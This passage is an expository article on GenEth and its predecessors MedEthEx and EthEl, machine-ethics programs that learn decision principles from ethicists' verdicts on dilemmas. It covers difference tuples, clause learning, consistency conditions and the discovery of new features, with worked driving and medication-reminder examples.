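# How GenEth discovers new ethically relevant features from dilemmas that ethicists have resolved

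## What is GenEth, and what did it inherit from earlier systems?

GenEth is a computer program that helps ethicists state the principles behind their judgments. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, developed it in the early 2010s. They work in machine ethics, which concerns how machines themselves behave rather than how people use them. An ethicist working with GenEth describes cases of one type of dilemma, each with two possible actions, and judges which action is ethically preferable in each case. The program learns a general principle from those judgments. It starts with no list of the ethically relevant features in the domain. The ethicist adds them one by one, and some are discovered only because two cases conflict.

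*GENETH* (Anderson and Anderson, 2013) gives the example of a machine that reminds a patient to take medicine and must decide whether to notify a human overseer when the patient does not take it. In one case, the medicine would make the patient a little more comfortable, and the patient, when reminded, does not want it at that time. The verdict is not to notify. In another case, the benefit is again small, but the patient does not respond at all, and the verdict is to notify. At that point GenEth recorded only harm, benefit and respect for the patient's autonomy for each action, and these values were the same in both cases. Because the verdicts were opposite, this was a contradiction, and GenEth had its user re-examine the two cases. The user decided that the second case lacked interaction, which GenEth was not yet recording. GenEth then added a duty to maximise interaction, and the user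 entered values for it in both cases, which resolved the contradiction.

Interaction is an ethically relevant feature here, meaning something about an action that counts for or against it. The Andersons took several years to reach the idea that a program could prompt an expert to name such a feature. They started from a theory of duty published in 1930 and a learning program they had finished by 2006.

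### Ross's duties and the question he left to intuition

The theory comes from *The Right and the Good*, by the philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross proposed that morality rests on several prima facie duties rather than one absolute duty. Each prima facie duty binds unless a stronger one overrides it. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) lists his seven duties: to keep promises, to make amends for wrongs, to return favours, to treat people as they deserve, to do good, to avoid causing harm, and to develop one's own talents. Ross allowed that the list could change.

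Before turning to Ross, the Andersons tried a simpler approach in a program called Jeremy, which carried out Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian arithmetic. The user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure an action would bring each person, on a scale from 2 to −2, and how likely that was. The program multiplied the two numbers for each person and added up the products. This was easy to run and always gave an answer, but a theory that counts only total pleasure can permit killing one person to save five, which most ethicists reject. Ross's list of duties separates doing good from avoiding harm and ranks avoiding harm higher. One feature of Jeremy carried over into the later systems, which combine the intensity of an effect, its duration and the number of people it affects into a single whole number, the degree to which an action satisfies or violates a duty.

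Ross does not provide a way to tell which duty takes priority when duties conflict. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, a 2009 article for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, Anderson and Anderson imagine someone who has promised to clean out his elderly parents' gutters today. As he leaves, a friend to whom he owes a favour phones to ask for a lift because her car has broken down. Fidelity supports cleaning the gutters, gratitude supports helping the friend, and the duty to do good supports both. Ross advised consulting intuition. The Andersons reply that a machine has no intuition to consult and that people are not much better placed, since they may have no intuition about the case, have conflicting ones, or favour whichever duty excuses what they wanted to do anyway.

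The 2006 article goes further and argues that without a decision procedure Ross's theory can be inconsistent, because an action can be right according to one duty and wrong according to another. That charge seems too strong. A prima facie duty is by definition only a consideration in favour of an action, and two considerations can oppose each other without contradiction. The charge of incompleteness does hold, because the theory gives no answer in the gutter case.

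The Andersons looked for a remedy in the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 described a procedure now known as reflective equilibrium. One generalises from intuitions about particular cases, tests the generalisation on further cases, adjusts it, and repeats until principle and intuition agree. The Andersons' version uses cases where duties conflict but ethicists agree on the right action, and a program does the generalising. In 2006, a new case that contradicted the principle always led to a change in the principle, never in the ethicists' verdicts. GenEth later let the ethicist withdraw a verdict, which is closer to what Rawls had in mind.

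### Learning a rule from examples

The generalising program uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that looks for logical rules. It needs positive examples, which are pairs of actions where the first is preferable to the second, and negative examples, which are pairs where it is not. The Andersons get the negative examples without extra work by reversing the positive ones. If accepting a patient's refusal is preferable to arguing with him, then the rule must not accept the same pair in reverse order.

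A rule is complete when it covers every positive example and consistent when it covers no negative one. The program begins with a rule under which every action is preferable to every other, which is complete but inconsistent, and then makes it more specific until it covers no negative examples. The result is a list of alternative clauses that a person can read. Because the program makes the rule only as specific as the examples require, the rule usually also covers cases that nobody has entered, and its answers in those cases are provisional.

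### MedEthEx

MedEthEx, short for Medical Ethics Expert, was the first system to combine these pieces. It handles one type of dilemma, in which a health worker has recommended a treatment, a competent adult patient has refused it, and the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Anderson and colleagues took the system's duties from the four in a standard textbook, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. They left out justice and kept nonmaleficence (not causing or allowing harm to the patient), beneficence (promoting the patient's welfare) and respect for autonomy.

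Each action gets a degree on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. The designers defined every number, so that −2 on nonmaleficence, for instance, means severe harm that the worker could have prevented. Autonomy uses only −1, +1 and +2, because the dilemma always involves autonomy, which rules out 0, and never goes as far as forced treatment, which rules out −2. Trying again always counts −1. Accepting the patient's decision counts +2 if the worker believes it is fully autonomous and +1 if not. A decision is not fully autonomous when it comes from misunderstanding, outside pressure, or something internal such as pain or irrational fear.

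These ranges allow 18 possible case profiles. One can reconstruct the count by multiplying three levels of harm at stake (nil, moderate or severe), three levels of benefit (nil, moderate or large) and two kinds of refusal (fully autonomous or not).

The 2009 article works through one of them. A patient with long-standing religious beliefs against medication refuses an antibiotic that would probably prevent complications, none of them likely to be severe. He understands the consequences. In the order autonomy, nonmaleficence, beneficence, the profile is:

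- Accept: +2, −1, −1
- Try again: −1, +1, +1

Accepting the refusal respects a fully autonomous choice but allows some avoidable harm and loses some benefit. Trying again prevents that harm and secures that benefit but does not respect the choice. According to the Andersons, medical ethicists would accept the refusal. The rows add up to 0 for accepting and +1 for trying again, so choosing the action with the higher total gives the wrong answer.

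MedEthEx learned from four other profiles. For each duty, the table gives the preferred action's degree minus the other action's degree, so a negative number means the preferred action serves that duty less well.

| Training case | Verdict | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic on long-standing religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
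| Refuses a medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of untrue rumours about its safety | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, having convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Refuses simple surgery on a disfiguring facial growth, apparently out of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

The program used these four cases and their reversals to derive the principle that a doctor should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would involve any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. Otherwise, the doctor should accept the refusal.

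The principle settles the milder antibiotic case, which was not among the four. Under its first clause, an action is preferable if it leads by at least 3 on autonomy. Accepting the patient's refusal leads by 2 − (−1) = 3, so the doctor should accept it. If the same patient refuses because of a false rumour, accepting drops one step to +1 on autonomy and the lead shrinks to 2. The profile is then identical to that of the chemotherapy case, so the doctor should try again.

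That sensitivity is also why the Andersons wanted logical rules instead of a set of weights. The training cases support that choice, because no positive weights *h*, *b* and *a* for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy fit all of them. The life-saving antibiotic case requires 3*a* > 4*h* + 4*b*, so *a* must be more than four thirds of *h* + *b*. The chemotherapy case requires 2*h* + 2*b* > 2*a*, so *a* must be less than *h* + *b*.

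Anderson and colleagues report that the principle gives the correct answer in all 14 remaining profiles. They judged correctness by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's discussion of similar cases, together with the judgment of the project's own ethicist. Learning from only four cases is less impressive than it sounds, because the four were well chosen. Among the 18 profiles, only the facial-growth case combines a large benefit at stake, no harm, and a refusal that is less than fully autonomous. Without it, no other case would force the program to learn that a large benefit can be enough by itself. The result shows how few cases can suffice when someone already knows where the boundaries lie. The Andersons claim that nobody had stated this principle explicitly before, although it was implicit in ethicists' judgments. They also note that it fits Ross's view that harming is worse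 than failing to help.

They then used the principle in a second system, EthEl, for the care of the elderly. EthEl decides when to remind a patient to take medication and when a refusal is serious enough to contact a supervisor. Contacting the supervisor corresponds to the doctor trying again, so the learned principle carried over unchanged. Unlike MedEthEx, which only advises a human being, EthEl itself acts on the answer.

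### From fixed duties to a dialogue

Both systems learned only how to balance three duties. Their designers had already decided that harm, benefit and autonomy were what mattered when a patient refused treatment, and how finely to grade each. The method would have failed if ethicists had given opposite verdicts on two cases with the same profile. Reversing the first case would have produced a negative example with the same numbers as the positive example from the second, and no rule can both cover and exclude the same numbers.

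In their 2009 article, Anderson and Anderson proposed to put that breakdown to use. Future work would drop the fixed duties and ranges and assume only that a dilemma involves at least one duty. A single duty that was enough for every case would be absolute, but the Andersons expected the cases to require more, which would support Ross. Dialogue with ethicists would determine how many duties were needed. Whenever ethicists recommended different actions in two dilemmas that appeared to have the same profile, either one dilemma contained a relevant feature not yet identified, or the scale for an existing duty was too coarse to separate them. GenEth's central idea is to treat an expert's inconsistency as evidence about how the cases are described before considering it a mistake.

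The inference assumes that two cases alike in every relevant respect must get the same verdict. Ross's theory does not supply this assumption, but the Andersons take it for granted, as most moral philosophers do. They also need ethicists to agree on at least some verdicts, and they defend that claim at more length.

*A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2011), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, moved the idea into its subtitle, which refers to machine learning of features, duties and decision principles "through a Dialogue with Ethicists". Of these, MedEthEx had learned only decision principles.

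GenEth appeared under its own name in the 2013 paper, written for a symposium on commonsense reasoning. In it, Anderson and Anderson say that the fixed duties and ranges in their earlier work had biased the learning, and they test the new program without them. GenEth and its user started with no duties and worked through medication-reminder cases until they had recovered the duties concerning harm, benefit and autonomy, along with a principle that gives answers equivalent to the old one for that dilemma. They then entered the case of the patient who stays silent, which the earlier research had not used. GenEth kept much of MedEthEx's method unchanged, including the comparison of two actions at a time, the whole-number degrees, the reversed cases as negative examples, and clauses that set minimum differences on duties.

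*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) is a second paper, published in June 2014 in the proceedings of that year's conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It extends the program to four domains: medication reminders, search and rescue, assisted driving, and the old MedEthEx question of whether to try again with a reluctant patient. The paper also answers a standard objection to describing cases by lists of numbers, that someone must fix the list in advance. GenEth can increase or decrease the number of features and the range of each to fit the cases. The Andersons credit this approach to a 2006 article by Alan Bundy and Fiona McNeill on changing representations in artificial intelligence.

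The longest account of GenEth is *GenEth* (2018), a 21-page article published in *Paladyn* that November. The article describes earlier work. The Andersons' project site, Machine Ethics, lists it together with the 2014 paper and dates the GenEth project to 2012–14.

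## How does GenEth turn a dilemma into numbers and learn a principle?

The 2014 paper explains GenEth's method mainly through an example from assisted driving. A driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something, and an automatic system must either take control of the car or leave the driver in control.

### From features to difference tuples

Anderson and Anderson build their representation from features, such as harm or respect for autonomy. Each action has a whole number for each feature, positive if the action involves the feature and negative if the feature is absent. Each feature has one corresponding duty, either to maximise it or to minimise it, and each action has a number for that duty, called a degree as in MedEthEx. The degree is the same as the feature's number if the duty is to maximise the feature, but has the opposite sign if the duty is to minimise it. For example,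 an action with +1 on harm has −1 on the duty to minimise harm. A higher degree is therefore better on every duty.

The program proposes a duty to maximise a feature if the feature is present in the preferred action or absent from the other, and a duty to minimise it in the opposite situation. The ethicist then confirms or rejects the proposal. This check is needed because an action can be preferable even though it has a bad feature or lacks a good one. Suppose respect for autonomy first came up in a case where the system should take over from a careless driver. The feature would be present in the action that the ethicist rejected, so the program would propose a duty to minimise respect for autonomy.

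GenEth represents an action as a tuple, or ordered list, of the degrees to which it satisfies or violates each duty. Anderson and Anderson hold that nothing else about an action matters ethically. As in MedEthEx, subtracting the other action's degrees from the preferred action's gives a positive case, and reversing the subtraction gives the negative case.

Two of the driving cases show how this works. In Case 1, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane, and the verdict is not to take control. In Case 2, the driver keeps going in and out of the lane with nothing ahead to avoid, and the verdict is to take control. The duties are to maximise collision prevention, staying in lane and respect for the driver's autonomy.

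| Case | Action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do not take control (preferred) | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 1 | Take control | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | Difference tuple | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 2 | Take control (preferred) | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | Do not take control | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | Difference tuple | 0 | +2 | −2 |

Subtraction removes whatever the two actions have in common. In Case 1 the car leaves its lane whoever is driving, so the lane violation disappears from the tuple. A 0 for collision can therefore mean that both actions prevent a collision or that neither does. Subtraction also makes the substantive assumption that the step from −1 to 0 in the degree of a duty equals the step from 0 to +1.

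During learning, the ethicist supplies the degrees, but a machine that later acts on the principle needs another way to get them. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) describe how they did this for a medication-reminder robot. An overseer entered when a dose was due, the most harm that missing it could cause and how many hours it would take for that harm to occur, along with similar figures for the benefit. The robot's software then adjusted the degrees as the hours passed.

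### The form of a principle

A principle is a test that a difference tuple passes or fails. For *n* duties and *m* clauses, its general form is:

preferable(*a*₁, *a*₂) if

(Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁,₁ and … and Δ*d*ₙ ≥ *v*ₙ,₁)

or …

or (Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁,ₘ and … and Δ*d*ₙ ≥ *v*ₙ,ₘ)

Here Δ*d*ᵢ is action *a*₁'s degree on duty *i* minus action *a*₂'s degree on it, and *v*ᵢ,ⱼ is the lower bound that clause *j* sets for that difference. A tuple satisfies a clause if it meets every bound in that clause, and it passes the test if it satisfies at least one clause.

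GenEth stores each clause as a tuple of lower bounds. In the driving example, degrees run from −1 to +1, so differences run from −2 to +2 and a bound of −2 excludes nothing. The clause (−2, 1, −2) therefore requires only that the action score at least 1 higher than the alternative on staying in lane. Because clauses have no upper bounds, an action that satisfies a clause will still satisfy it if it does better on any duty. This limits what principles can express and what GenEth can learn.

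### Learning from two driving cases

Suppose the ethicist has entered only Case 1. The program has one positive tuple, (0, 0, 2), and one negative tuple, (0, 0, −2). It begins with the single clause (−2, −2, −2), which accepts both, and raises the lower bounds until the clause no longer accepts the negative tuple. The bounds on collision and lane can't separate the two tuples, which have the same values there. Raising the autonomy bound from −2 to −1 excludes the negative tuple but keeps the positive one. The principle is now ((−2, −2, −1)), under which an action is preferable unless it scores 2 lower than the alternative on autonomy.

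This principle gets Case 2 backwards. It rejects the positive tuple (0, 2, −2) because of the −2 on autonomy, and it accepts the negative tuple (0, −2, 2). When the ethicist enters Case 2, the program goes back to (−2, −2, −2) and learns from both cases together:

1. It raises the autonomy bound to −1, which excludes (0, 0, −2), and the lane bound to −1, which excludes (0, −2, 2). The clause is now (−2, −1, −1).
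2. This clause accepts Case 1 but not Case 2, so the program sets Case 1 aside and starts another clause at (−2, −2, −2) for Case 2.
3. The autonomy bound in the new clause has to stay at −2, because Case 2 has −2 there. The program raises the lane bound instead. At −1 or 0, the clause would still accept the reversal of Case 1, which has 0 on lane. At 1, it excludes both reversals and still accepts Case 2.

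The result is ((−2, −1, −1), (−2, 1, −2)). All four tuples come out as they should:

| Tuple | Clause (−2, −1, −1) | Clause (−2, 1, −2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: (0, 0, 2) | Passes | Fails on lane | Accepted |
| Case 2: (0, 2, −2) | Fails on autonomy | Passes | Accepted |
| Case 1 reversed: (0, 0, −2) | Fails on autonomy | Fails on lane | Rejected |
| Case 2 reversed: (0, −2, 2) | Fails on lane | Fails on lane | Rejected |

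In words, an action is preferable if it is better at keeping the car in its lane, or if it is at most one step worse on each of lane keeping and autonomy. The principle does not yet depend on collision, because the two actions were equal on it in both cases.

Lowering any bound in this principle would let in one of the reversals. With more cases, the program may have to choose between equally good sets of clauses. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged this for MedEthEx, whose learning program favoured clauses that restricted as few duties as possible.

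### How much the learned principle leaves open

After only two cases, the learned principle is very general. Differences on lane and autonomy can combine in 25 ways. By calculation, 18 of these combinations satisfy the principle, and for 11 of those 18 the reversed combination also satisfies it, so each action counts as preferable to the other.

One of the 11 is the tie, (0, 0, 0), where acceptance in both directions does little harm. Another is (0, −1, −1), where the supposedly preferable action is worse on both lane and autonomy. Acceptance in both directions could mean that no preference has been found yet, and the Andersons similarly describe the starting rule as stating that all actions are equally preferable. But they also say that a principle can define a transitive relation and so sort actions into ranked groups, and the two-case principle is not transitive. Take three actions that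 are equal on collision and have −1, 0 and +1 on both lane and autonomy. The principle accepts the −1 action over the 0 action and the 0 action over the +1 action, but it rejects the −1 action over the +1 action.

Anderson and Anderson discussed a simple version of this problem in 2013. With one duty and a single case whose difference is +2, raising the lower bound from −2 to −1 excludes the reversed case (−2) but still accepts ties (0). They therefore counted ties as negative cases and raised the bound to 1. The driving example omits that step. With it, the clause (−2, −1, −1) would become (−2, −1, 1), and the principle would no longer accept an action that was worse on both lane and autonomy.

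Their more general defence is that answers about untested cases are provisional. In the MedEthEx article, Anderson and colleagues assumed that a region without negative examples was positive until a case showed otherwise. This assumption is reasonable while an ethicist is still adding cases, but letting a machine act on such a principle that early would be risky.

### When a fitting principle exists

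The learning can succeed only if some principle accepts every positive tuple and rejects every negative one. The Andersons do not say when such a principle exists, but the form of a clause implies a condition. A principle exists exactly when no two positive tuples, including a tuple paired with itself, add up to zero or less on every duty.

The proof has three steps:

1. Any clause that accepts *p* has bounds no higher than *p*'s own numbers. It therefore accepts every tuple that is at least as high as *p* on every duty. The narrowest clause that accepts *p* is the one whose bounds are *p* itself, or "at least *p*".
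2. The negative tuple for *q* is −*q*. The clause "at least *p*" wrongly accepts it exactly when −*q* ≥ *p* on every duty, which is the same as *p* + *q* ≤ 0 on every duty. If the narrowest clause accepts −*q*, so does every other clause that accepts *p*, and no principle can fit.
3. If there is no such pair, one can write a clause "at least *p*" for each case and join the clauses with "or". The resulting principle accepts every positive tuple and no negative one.

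The idea behind "at least *p*" already appears in the MedEthEx article. Anderson and colleagues call it a commonsense inference that a case is positive if it equals or exceeds a positive training case. The principle made up only of such clauses would be of little practical use because it would cover almost no new cases. It matters here because it shows whether a better principle can be found.

The driving cases meet the condition. Case 1 added to itself gives (0, 0, 4), Case 2 added to itself gives (0, 4, −4), and Case 1 added to Case 2 gives (0, 2, 0). Each sum is above zero on at least one duty.

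### Why the Andersons chose rules

Anderson and Anderson reject the most obvious alternative, which is to give each duty a fixed weight and prefer the action with the higher weighted total. They do so because, they say, they had formally proved in earlier work that linear weights cannot capture how duties relate. The life-saving antibiotic and chemotherapy cases from MedEthEx support this claim.

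The condition for a fitting principle shows how the two methods differ. If a set of weights gives every case a positive score, it also gives a positive score to any sum of those cases, even when a case is counted more than once. So no set of non-negative weights can fit the cases if some such sum is zero or less on every duty. By a standard theorem on linear inequalities, non-negative weights fail only when such a sum exists. GenEth's clauses fail only when a sum of two cases is zero or less on every duty.

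MedEthEx listed its duties in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy. The antibiotic case, (−4, −4, 3), and the chemotherapy case, (2, 2, −2), add up to (−2, −2, 1), which is positive on autonomy, so they don't rule out a set of clauses. Adding the chemotherapy case a second time gives (0, 0, −1), which rules out weights. A weighted total has to count a lead of 3 on autonomy as one and a half times a lead of 2, whereas a clause can make only the lead of 3 decisive.

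The driving cases do not support the argument against weights, so the case for rules in this domain needs a different justification. A weight of 2 for lane and 1 for autonomy gives the right answer in Cases 1 and 2. The 2014 paper has six driving cases, with speed and imminent harm as further duties. A calculation shows that weights of 2 for lane and imminent harm, and 1 for collision, autonomy and speed, fit all six.

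The Andersons' other main reason is that a principle's choices can be explained. When a principle selects an action, one can identify the clause that the action satisfied and the case that led to it. If a system takes over from a weaving driver, the explanation could be the clause about staying in lane and then Case 2. The Andersons contrast this with support vector machines, a statistical method that finds a boundary between positive and negative examples. These can handle relationships that weights cannot, but the Andersons call their explanatory power "next to nil". Other techniques can extract rules from them afterwards, but the rules may overlap or leave gaps, or the technique may require holding back some training cases, which is a serious drawback when ethicists have agreed on only a handful.

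Decision trees are a stronger alternative. A decision tree classifies a case through a series of questions, such as whether the lead on lane is more than 1, and a small tree is easy to read. Anderson and Anderson grant that building one seems more rigorous, but they object that a tree built from the driving cases, however its questions are chosen, gives a rule that covers fewer new examples and is harder to understand.

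However, wider coverage is not always an advantage. A decision tree built from Cases 1 and 2 and their reversals, with each dividing line halfway between observed values, accepts an action that leads by more than 1 on lane, or one that is less than 1 behind on lane and ahead on autonomy. It covers 9 of the 25 combinations, compared with 18 for GenEth's principle. But the tree never accepts both a combination and its reversal, so it gives a clear preference for 18 of the 25, compared with GenEth's 14. Much of GenEth's extra coverage comes from accepting both a combination and its reversal, which leaves the preference between them unsettled.

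The 2006 article gave a further reason for using inductive logic programming, which can express many kinds of relationship. Nobody knew in advance which kind held among duties, so it seemed wise not to exclude any. GenEth uses little of this expressive power because its clauses contain only lower bounds. By 2014, Anderson and Anderson had come to think that the subject did not seem to require a richer logic.

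### Three ways for learning to fail

If two positive tuples add up to zero or less on every duty, the ethicist's verdicts and the recorded degrees are inconsistent with each other. This can happen in three ways.

The simplest involves only one case. If *p* + *p* ≤ 0 on every duty, then *p* ≤ 0 on every duty, so the preferred action does no better than the other on any recorded duty. If the ethicist had left autonomy out of Case 1, its tuple would be (0, 0) for collision and lane, with no recorded reason for leaving the driver in control. GenEth's plausibility check, which Anderson and Anderson describe in the 2013 paper, detects this by requiring the preferred action to satisfy at least one duty more than the other action does, or to violate it less.

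A contradiction involves two cases with *q* = −*p*. Suppose another driver weaves in and out of the lane to avoid potholes, but the ethicist records only collision, lane and autonomy, with the same degrees as in Case 2. If the verdict is to leave this driver in control, the positive tuple is (0, −2, 2), which is the negative tuple of Case 2. GenEth checks each new case against earlier ones for contradictions.

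Two cases can also have opposite tuples without having the same degrees. In Case 2, both actions score +1 on preventing a collision. If both actions scored −1 in the pothole case, subtraction would still give 0, and learning would still be impossible. The Andersons define ethically identical cases as having the same features to the same degree, so this pair would not count as identical. To find such a pair, a check has to compare the differences as well as the original degrees.

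In a dominance clash, one verdict undermines another, even though neither case is implausible by itself and the two are not exact opposites. For example, considering only lane and autonomy, one case might have the tuple (2, −2) and another (−2, 1), which add up to (0, −1). In the first, taking control gains two steps on lane and loses two on autonomy, and the ethicist thinks the gain is worth the loss. In the second, taking control would gain the same two steps on lane and lose only one on autonomy, yet the ethicist thinks it is not worth it. If the larger loss of autonomy was acceptable, the smaller one should be too, unless something else distinguishes the cases.

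With more duties, two cases can clash without such fine differences in degree. Case 2, with (0, 2, −2), would clash with a case whose tuple was (−2, −2, 2). In Case 2, staying in lane is enough to justify overriding the driver. In the other case, overriding the driver would keep the car in its lane and also prevent a collision, with the same loss of autonomy, but the verdict is to leave the driver alone. As with a contradiction, an ethicist who stands by both verdicts must have some further consideration in mind. Yet both cases pass the plausibility check, and a search for opposite tuples does not detect the clash.

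None of the Andersons' 2013, 2014 and 2015 papers mentions this kind of conflict. The 2013 paper describes checks for implausible verdicts and for contradictions, and the other two discuss only contradictions. The description of the learning process also doesn't cover what happens if no principle fits. According to the 2014 paper, the program keeps adding clauses and raising bounds until it has covered every positive case and no negative one. It could never reach that point if the cases included a dominance clash.

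## What makes the system ask for a new feature?

When a verdict fails the plausibility check or contradicts an earlier verdict, GenEth prompts the ethicist to look for something missing from the description. Features also enter without this prompt, because an ethicist describing a case usually mentions some of what matters in it. In the medication-reminder dialogue that Anderson and Anderson published in 2013, the user named two of the four features while describing cases and the other two only after a check had failed.

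### How features enter

The 2013 and 2014 papers describe five routes by which a feature can reach the program:

1. The ethicist names the feature while entering a case. GenEth asks which features the two actions involve and how strongly. Users can also add a feature through the interface without entering a case.
2. The plausibility check fails because no recorded duty favours the preferred action.
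3. A new case contradicts an earlier one. GenEth then asks the user to change a verdict, add a feature or widen the range of an existing one.
4. The ethicist rejects the direction of a proposed duty, for example by denying that there is a duty to minimise benefit.
5. GenEth asks for a kind of case that it does not yet have, and the case that the ethicist supplies involves something new.

If the ethicist replies that a feature's direction is wrong, the description may be incomplete. The feature must then count against the action she prefers, so something else must count in favour of that action. If she has not already recorded what that is, the plausibility check will fail.

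Requests for new cases work less directly. According to Anderson and Anderson, GenEth looks for duties, or combinations of duties, that the principle does not yet mention. It also looks for cases that favour the opposite action from an existing case, and for cases that have the same features and degrees as an earlier case but a different verdict. The last of these is a request for a contradiction. Each request can bring in a case that makes a check fail, though none identifies a missing feature.

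GenEth can identify two cases that conflict, or an action that needs something in its favour, but it has no list of candidate features to suggest, so the ethicist has to supply the missing feature. The journalist Jonathon Keats, in *Designing a Moral Machine*, compares the interface's sequence of prompts to a philosophy professor's dialogue with her students. The comparison is a little generous, because a professor can suggest what a student has overlooked.

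A feature is therefore a prompted discovery only if the ethicist names it in reply to a failed check. The driving example in the 2014 paper contains no prompted discoveries. The ethicist named collision prevention, staying in lane and respect for autonomy with Case 1, and added keeping within the speed limit and preventing imminent harm with Case 3. In Case 3, a driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, and the verdict is not to take control. No check had failed, because on the original three duties alone Case 3 has the same tuple as Case 1, (0, 0, 2), and the same verdict.

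The plausibility check would have caught the omission two cases later. In Case 5, a driver is greatly exceeding the speed limit for no apparent reason, and the verdict is to take control. On the original three duties, the tuple would be (0, 0, −2), because taking control reduces the driver's autonomy and has no recorded benefit. GenEth would then have had to ask what justified taking control. It didn't need to, because the ethicist had already mentioned speed.

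### Changing the vocabulary after a failure

Anderson and Anderson cite Alan Bundy and Fiona McNeill's article *Representation as a Fluent* as the inspiration for this flexible representation. In artificial intelligence, a fluent is something that can change from one situation to the next. Programs that reason about the world usually keep a fixed vocabulary and change only the statements expressed in it. Bundy and McNeill proposed that the vocabulary should also be able to change, for instance when a program's reasoning fails.

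Bundy's later work applied the idea to episodes in physics. Stars in spiral galaxies do not orbit at the speeds physicists would predict from the visible matter. One repair divides the galaxy into visible stars and invisible dark matter, which adds a new kind of thing to the theory. Another repair, modified Newtonian dynamics, keeps the visible matter and changes the law of gravity. The failed prediction alone does not determine which repair is right.

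A failed check in GenEth shows that its current duties and degrees cannot express the ethicist's verdicts. Adding a duty or widening the range of degrees changes what they can express. Anderson and Anderson say that the Metaobject Protocol, a facility of their programming language, Allegro Common Lisp, made this practical. The protocol lets a program change the structure of its own data types while it is running.

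Bundy's larger goal was to have machines control changes of representation. GenEth automatically detects the failure and handles some of the routine steps that follow, such as setting the range of a new duty and converting features into duties, but a person still supplies the new concept.

### Four medication cases

The 2013 dialogue about notifying an overseer has four cases. The table shows their tuples on entry and at the end, with the differences in the order harm, benefit, autonomy, interaction. The tuples on entry are shorter because the later duties did not yet exist.

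| Case | Situation | Verdict | Tuple on entry | Final tuple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patient refuses; missing the dose would cause harm | Notify | (2) | (2, 0, −2, 0) |
| 2 | Patient does not want it; small benefit | Do not notify | (0, −2) | (0, −2, 2, 0) |
| 3 | Patient does not want it; considerable benefit | Notify | (0, 2, −2) | (0, 4, −2, 0) |
| 4 | Patient does not respond; small benefit | Notify | (0, 2, −2) | (0, 2, −2, 2) |

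The paper gives explicit degrees for interaction only in Case 4. The zeros for interaction in the other three cases are assumed, because those patients did respond. The zeros for harm and benefit likewise stand for duties that a case, as described, does not involve.

**Case 1** introduces harm. The user explains that notifying is preferable because harm is present if the system does not notify. GenEth proposes a duty to minimise harm, and the user confirms it. The program then sets the smallest range, from −1 to +1, and gives notifying +1 and not notifying −1. The difference is 2, and the principle is:

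Δharm ≥ −1

The paper states this and the later principles as conditions for preferring notifying to not notifying. They also have to work in the other direction, because the verdict in Case 2 is not to notify. One can read them as tests of whichever action comes first, where Δ is that action's value minus the other's.

GenEth has no case in which not notifying is preferable, so it requests one when the user asks for guidance. The user enters Case 2, in which a patient does not want a medicine that would only make him more comfortable, and names benefit as the new feature. Benefit is absent from the preferred action, so GenEth proposes a duty to minimise it. When the user does not confirm this, GenEth changes the duty to maximising benefit. Notifying gets +1 and not notifying gets −1.

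The preferred action is now 2 points worse on benefit and no better on harm, so the case fails the plausibility check. GenEth determines that widening the range for benefit would not help, so it asks the user for a feature that is present in not notifying and makes that action preferable. The user answers that not notifying respects the patient's autonomy, and confirms a duty to maximise respect for autonomy. Not notifying gets +1 on this duty and notifying gets −1, which changes the case to (0, −2, 2).

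GenEth then asks the user to reconsider Case 1. The patient in that case also refused the medicine, so notifying the overseer had a cost in autonomy that nobody had recorded. The user gives notifying −1 on autonomy and not notifying +1, and the tuple for Case 1 becomes (2, 0, −2). In a later paper, Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, use the same conflict between harm and autonomy to illustrate difference tuples. The principle after the two cases is:

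Δharm ≥ 1

or (Δharm ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1)

The harm clause accepts Case 1. Its bound must be at least 1 to exclude the reversal of Case 2, which has 0 on harm and the same −2 on autonomy as Case 1. The other clause accepts Case 2, where respecting the patient's wishes does not lead to harm.

GenEth learned that preventing harm takes priority over autonomy only because the user went back to Case 1 and recorded the conflict between them. If the user had left the case's tuple at (2, 0, 0), the single clause "Δharm ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1" would have fitted both cases. By calculation, that clause gives no preference when preventing harm means overriding a refusal, because notifying trails by 2 on autonomy and not notifying trails by 2 on harm.

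**Case 3** tests benefit, which is not yet part of the principle. GenEth can remove redundant features, but two cases would be weak evidence that benefit is redundant. The program prompts the user for a case in which the preferred action does better on benefit. The user enters one in which the patient again does not want the medicine, but it would make debilitating symptoms disappear. The verdict is to notify.

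On the recorded duties, notifying leads by 2 on benefit and trails by 2 on autonomy, exactly as in Case 2, where the verdict was not to notify. GenEth reports a contradiction. The user decides that benefit needs a wider range and gives notifying +2 and not notifying −2 in Case 3. The tuple becomes (0, 4, −2), while Case 2 stays at (0, −2, 2). The principle is now:

Δharm ≥ 1

or Δbenefit ≥ 3

or (Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1)

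The wider range changes the principle in two places. A large benefit now has its own clause, with a bound of 3 because the clause must reject the reversal of Case 2, which has a benefit value of 2. The last clause also gains a bound on benefit. Without that bound, it would accept the reversal of Case 3, in which respecting a refusal means losing a large benefit.

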